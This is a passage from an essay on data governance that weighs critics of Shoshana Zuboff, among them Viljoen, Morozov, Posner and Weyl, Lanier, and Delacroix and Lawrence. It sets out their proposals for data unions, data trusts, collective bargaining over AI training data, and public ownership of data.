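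This reply works when companies pay for data they would otherwise take for free, but the payments in Atlanta and Nairobi brought in data that the companies did not already have, as did Neon's. Few people would have let a stranger record their phone calls for nothing, but Neon paid for the recordings and became one of the most downloaded apps in Apple's American store. Its terms gave the company an "irrevocable" and "royalty-free" license to the recordings, so its users sold all later uses along with the first.

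Neon said it recorded only its user's side of a call unless both people had the app. But one side of a conversation can reveal a good deal about the other person. If a woman tells her sister, a Neon user, about a diagnosis and the sister repeats it aloud, the app would record it and the woman would get none of the money. Poor people who refuse to sell their data face the same problem if many of their neighbors sell, because companies can still infer much about them from their neighbors' data.

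## Critics who want data unions, data trusts or common ownership

Neighbors whose data reveal information about each other could agree not to sell, or to sell only together. Zuboff objects that data ownership is "an individual solution when collective solutions are required". That description fits Pentland's plan, in which each owner deals with companies alone, but it does not obviously fit a data union, a data trust or common ownership.

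Two critics answer Zuboff by name. Morozov reviews her book in *Capitalism’s New Clothes* (2019), and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), counts her among reformers who put too much weight on the individual. Others propose rival remedies without arguing against her. Among them, Lanier, Posner and the economist Glen Weyl favor data unions, and Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence favor data trusts. Zuboff does not seem to have replied to any of these critics in print, so readers must mostly infer her answers from her principles.

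### Bargaining over data

In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl proposed that companies treat data as labor. Someone who posts a photograph or corrects a translation helps produce the software that learns from it, and Posner and Weyl think the company should pay her for that work. Viljoen explains that they prefer this to treating data as capital because it accounts for the part people play in creating the value.

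Posner and Weyl want data unions to bargain over that pay. A union could call a strike in which its members stayed off Facebook for a day. The members are also the audience for the advertisements, so the company would lose revenue as well as data, whereas a strike by car workers does not usually include the carmaker's customers.

Lanier and Weyl described similar bodies in the *Harvard Business Review* that year. These "mediators of individual data" would negotiate for their members and owe them loyalty. Under what Lanier and Weyl call "data dignity", their aim, people would earn money from their own data and pay for services that rely on other people's. In 2019 Lanier thought a household of four might earn up to $20,000 a year, compared with the few dollars that Meta's profit would provide. The figure depends on AI doing far more of the economy's work and on the people who supply the data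 getting a large share of the proceeds.

In an April 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, Lanier applied the idea to generative AI. He argued that if someone asks a model for an animated film about her children in an oil-painted world of talking cats, any painters, cat portraitists and voice actors who contributed most to the result should be paid. He expected only a few exceptional contributors to earn money at first, with unions and guilds later extending payment to others. Because contributions to a neural network are so hard to measure, a guild might do better to negotiate a flat rate.

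Hollywood's unions have shown that bargaining can also limit what companies do. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios cannot require writers to use AI. The actors' union won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent to make a digital replica of them, and must pay for it. Zuboff's comparison with a child's working hours leaves out this bargaining over permission as well as price.

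The Writers Guild had about 11,500 members whom the studios could not easily replace. Viljoen gives several reasons why Facebook's users are in a weaker position. A few large buyers know what the data are worth, but the scattered sellers do not. Users also do not think of themselves as a group. Because data collection is painless, it does not anger people the way a dangerous factory would.

American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it generally forbids independent sellers from fixing prices together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to take court-appointed cases until their fees went up. Employees' unions have an exemption, and data unions would probably need one too. Zuboff could support that, since she asks lawmakers to back new forms of collective action, as they once protected workers' rights "to organise, to bargain collectively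 and to strike".

This comparison is a problem for Zuboff's argument about legitimacy. Workers who bargain over wages accept that an employer may hire them. If that bargaining is acceptable, she needs to explain why bargaining over data is wrong. She would presumably say that employing adults is legitimate but taking their experience is not, so users should organize to end the taking. That position is consistent, but it makes the number of people bargaining irrelevant, because she would still reject a collective solution in which a union of a billion members sold all their data.

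Her worry about incentives is more damaging to data unions. The United Mine Workers campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because its members' jobs depended on coal. A data union whose members relied on its payments might fight a ban on human futures markets for the same reason. But miners' strikes helped win the federal mine safety law of 1969. A data union might similarly do the most to make data collection less harmful while resisting attempts to end it.

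### Trustees and their duties

Delacroix, a law professor, and Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed "bottom-up" data trusts in a 2019 paper. People would pool rights they already have, such as the GDPR's rights to see their data and have it deleted, and trustees would exercise those rights on their behalf. English law requires a trustee to be loyal to the beneficiaries alone, whereas a company's directors must also consider its shareholders. People could choose among trusts and move between them. One trust might share health records with researchers, another might seek payment, and a third might refuse nearly every request.

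This plan does not require anyone to own data. Zuboff could object that it begins with data that companies have already taken, but a trust could also instruct companies to stop collecting. A trustee could turn down all the contracts that come with a Nest thermostat. For people who want to refuse, a trust would make the epistemic rights Zuboff proposes much easier to use.

Zuboff would have to decide whether someone may hand an inalienable right to a trustee. The same problem arose with the EU's Data Governance Act. Viljoen reports that many commentators thought the draft would violate fundamental rights by letting people transfer inalienable rights over their data to institutions. According to the preamble to the final act, people cannot waive their GDPR rights. Appointing an agent whom they can dismiss at any time seems compatible with that rule, just as it seems compatible with a patient's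 right to refuse treatment.

Pilots have delivered little of what Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, ran three in 2018 and 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. They mostly concerned organizations' data, and the institute's legal advisers thought trust law was the wrong basis for them. Delacroix and Lawrence later helped to lead an initiative that backed three more, including one for patients' records held by family doctors. None of the six seems to have bargained with a large platform.

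A plan in Toronto gives Zuboff better grounds for suspicion. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a neighborhood full of sensors there. When residents protested, it proposed a civic data trust. Viljoen says that the proposal bundled permission to collect data with permission to use it, and increased private control over more sensitive data. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020. A data trust designed by the company that wants the data is very different from one that users choose.

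The Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. It requires companies that broker data to notify a public authority and keep that business separate from their others, and it bars them from using the data for their own ends. Brokers that serve individuals must act in those people's best interests, which is close to a trustee's duty. Nonprofits can register as "data altruism organizations", but few have. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary for brokers. The European Parliament and the member states were considering the proposal in 2026.

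Roy Kamp, in *From property to power*, describes the EU's recent data laws as part of a shift of power among regulators, companies and individuals. The shift has been small for data trusts so far. One of these laws imposed duties on brokers but did not require platforms to negotiate with them.

### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

Even a loyal trustee may do nothing for people outside the trust. Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn what groups of people have in common, so that they can act on anyone who shares the same features. She calls people's relations with the companies that collect their data "vertical" and their relations with others like them "horizontal". In her view, the law deals with vertical relations and neglects horizontal ones.

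In Salome Viljoen's main example, Adam uploads a picture of his tattoo, and a company, TattooView AI, identifies it as a gang tattoo. The authorities then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Owning his data might earn Adam some money, and a fundamental right over it would let him refuse to share it or object to its use against him, but neither would help Ben. Viljoen told Strickler in *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions* that the usual reforms "have nothing meaningful to say for Ben". Most private data trusts would not help him either, because they answer only to the people whose data they hold.

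Viljoen calls reformers who want people to sell data "propertarians". She calls those who treat data as an extension of the person "dignitarians", and includes Zuboff among them. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also takes the dignitarian view, describing personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person".

The label fits only half of Zuboff's program. Her epistemic rights might well leave Ben unprotected. But her ban on human futures markets would apply whatever Adam chose, so it could protect someone like Ben from an insurer that wanted to buy a prediction about him. It might not protect him from the police, because Zuboff has business customers in mind and a gang label is a claim about what Ben is, not a prediction of what he will do.

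Although Viljoen is a critic of Zuboff, her view on payment is close to Zuboff's. She warns that a lawful market in data can legitimize what buyers do later, and cites US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which bought access to a database of people's movements from the company Venntel. Under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, ICE might have needed a warrant to get the same data directly from phone carriers or app companies, so buying access gave it a stronger legal position. Zuboff's argument that trade legitimizes taking has lacked this kind of evidence. The people in the database had not sold their data themselves, but a market in which they did would probably give ICE an even better defense.

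Viljoen and Zuboff disagree most about compulsory collection. Viljoen imagines two organizations that record every time a household fills a kettle, waters its herbs or brushes its teeth. Watercorp, a company, uses the data to sell bottled drinks and to tell insurers and employers about people's habits. Waterorg is the public water authority in a place where droughts are frequent and the poorest districts face the greatest risk of shutoffs. It aims to share water fairly.

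A resident named Cate objects to Waterorg's plan. An individual right would let her opt out, but Waterorg could still estimate her water use from similar households. If many others opted out, the estimates might become too inaccurate for planning, and the poorest districts would suffer most. Viljoen thinks Waterorg may collect data even from people who object, provided that everyone affected has an equal say in the purposes and limits of the collection. Watercorp could not justify its data collection that way, however much it paid for the data.

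Zuboff would probably accept Waterorg's purpose. She has called the world's digital information a public good, as Viljoen notes, and she would allow data collection that serves people and communities. Compulsory collection is harder to reconcile with epistemic rights. But she does not propose abolishing tax returns, so she too needs to explain when a democracy may require people to provide information.

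Viljoen's examples of responsible public collection include the US Census, which has strict confidentiality rules. But in 1942 the Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by neighborhood, which helped the Army force them into camps even though the counts named nobody. This supports Viljoen's claim that data can harm a group without identifying its members, and it also shows why Zuboff wants rights that a majority cannot vote away. Viljoen would keep some individual rights, such as a right not to be picked out from aggregate data. That right would not have stopped the Army, though a flat ban on using census data to detain people might have.

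### Public ownership

Morozov goes further than Viljoen and asks who owns the companies and their machines. He thinks Zuboff focuses on surveillance and neglects capitalism. Her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), uses the word "capitalism" only once, in a quotation. It examines whether workers or managers would control the computer's record of the work, and mostly leaves out who owned the firm.

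cristobalrn (2021), in *Capitalism’s new clothes*, a detailed Spanish summary of the review, sets out the rest of the case. Zuboff once hoped for a better kind of capitalism, with Apple as its model, in which companies would collect data only to improve their services. Morozov replies that Amazon uses data from its Kindle readers both to recommend books and to advertise. He thinks a simpler theory explains this: companies pursue long-term profit, and they collect data when it helps. Uber lost billions of dollars to beat its rivals, and the data it gathered were a means to that end.

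If Morozov is right, a ban on human futures markets would stop one way of making money from data, and companies would look for others. He also says that Zuboff's focus on users leaves out other people Google profits from, such as those who make the websites it indexes for free. This point matters more now that companies train AI systems on the work of people who may never use those systems. A right over one's private experience does little for someone whose published article is used in this way.

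cristobalrn reports that Morozov faults Zuboff for ignoring more equal forms of data ownership beyond private property. He would add social rights to her individual ones, including a right to an internet built on cooperation instead of profit. The review does not say how common ownership would work, but there are several models:

- Barcelona, whose "data commons" Morozov described in a 2018 report with Francesca Bria, then the city's technology chief, required suppliers such as Vodafone to give the city data they gathered while serving it.
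- Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed treating data like a drug patent. Viljoen explains that a company would have exclusive use for some years, after which a public body would manage the data for everyone.
- *surveillance capitalism* (2019), a blog post that answers Zuboff's passage on data ownership directly, says common ownership could simply mean taxing the companies that gather data.

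Zuboff's objection to starting from existing data works well against Nahles's plan. If Facebook should never have analyzed the woman's exclamation points, the state should not inherit the analysis ten years later. A tax would also let companies keep taking data. The objection is weaker against a city that decides for itself what to collect and has no advertisements to sell. Barcelona, for example, can count bicycles without predicting what people will buy.

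Morozov is less fair when he says that Zuboff's sovereign consumer can make no collective demands except more and better things to buy. Banning a market is a collective demand, and she asks citizens and lawmakers to make it together. But in the same essay she also calls for laws that favor companies willing to break with surveillance capitalism, and predicts that they could win "just about every person on Earth as their customer", which gives his criticism some support.

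### The sovereign individual

In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff says the first principle of a democratic digital future is to return epistemic rights to "the sovereign individual", and she calls this ideal the most powerful bulwark against tyranny. A few pages later, she asks for new "collective action paradigms" and criticizes data ownership.

These positions are compatible if people win a right together and then hold it individually, as with the right to vote. But property rights also work this way, since legislatures create them and individuals hold them. An epistemic right is therefore as individual as data ownership, even though its holder cannot sell it. The collective part of Zuboff's program is her proposed ban on human futures markets, which no individual could waive.

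Zuboff also writes that the right to turn life into data belongs to "individuals and communities", but she doesn't say what happens when they disagree. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai tribe to study diabetes. Others used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, which concerned every member, including those who had given no blood. In 2010 the university returned the samples and paid $700,000 to 41 members. The Navajo Nation had already imposed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. The moratorium protects people from what their relatives' blood reveals, but it also prevents Navajo who want to take part in research from doing so.

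Viljoen could defend the Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research if the Navajo decided on it democratically. Zuboff's principles support both the nation and a member who disagrees with it. The economist Dennis Snower and his coauthors would give people control of data about themselves and groups control of "collective data", but a genome belongs in both categories.

Connected by Data's *People Power vs Surveillance Capitalism* (2022) reports a discussion of the "missing middle" between individual consent and government regulation, where affected communities would help manage data. One speaker called for an "abolitionist conversation" instead of one about regulating big technology companies. Abolition and community management can work together, since a legislature could ban the sale of predictions about people and a town could still decide what its water meters record.
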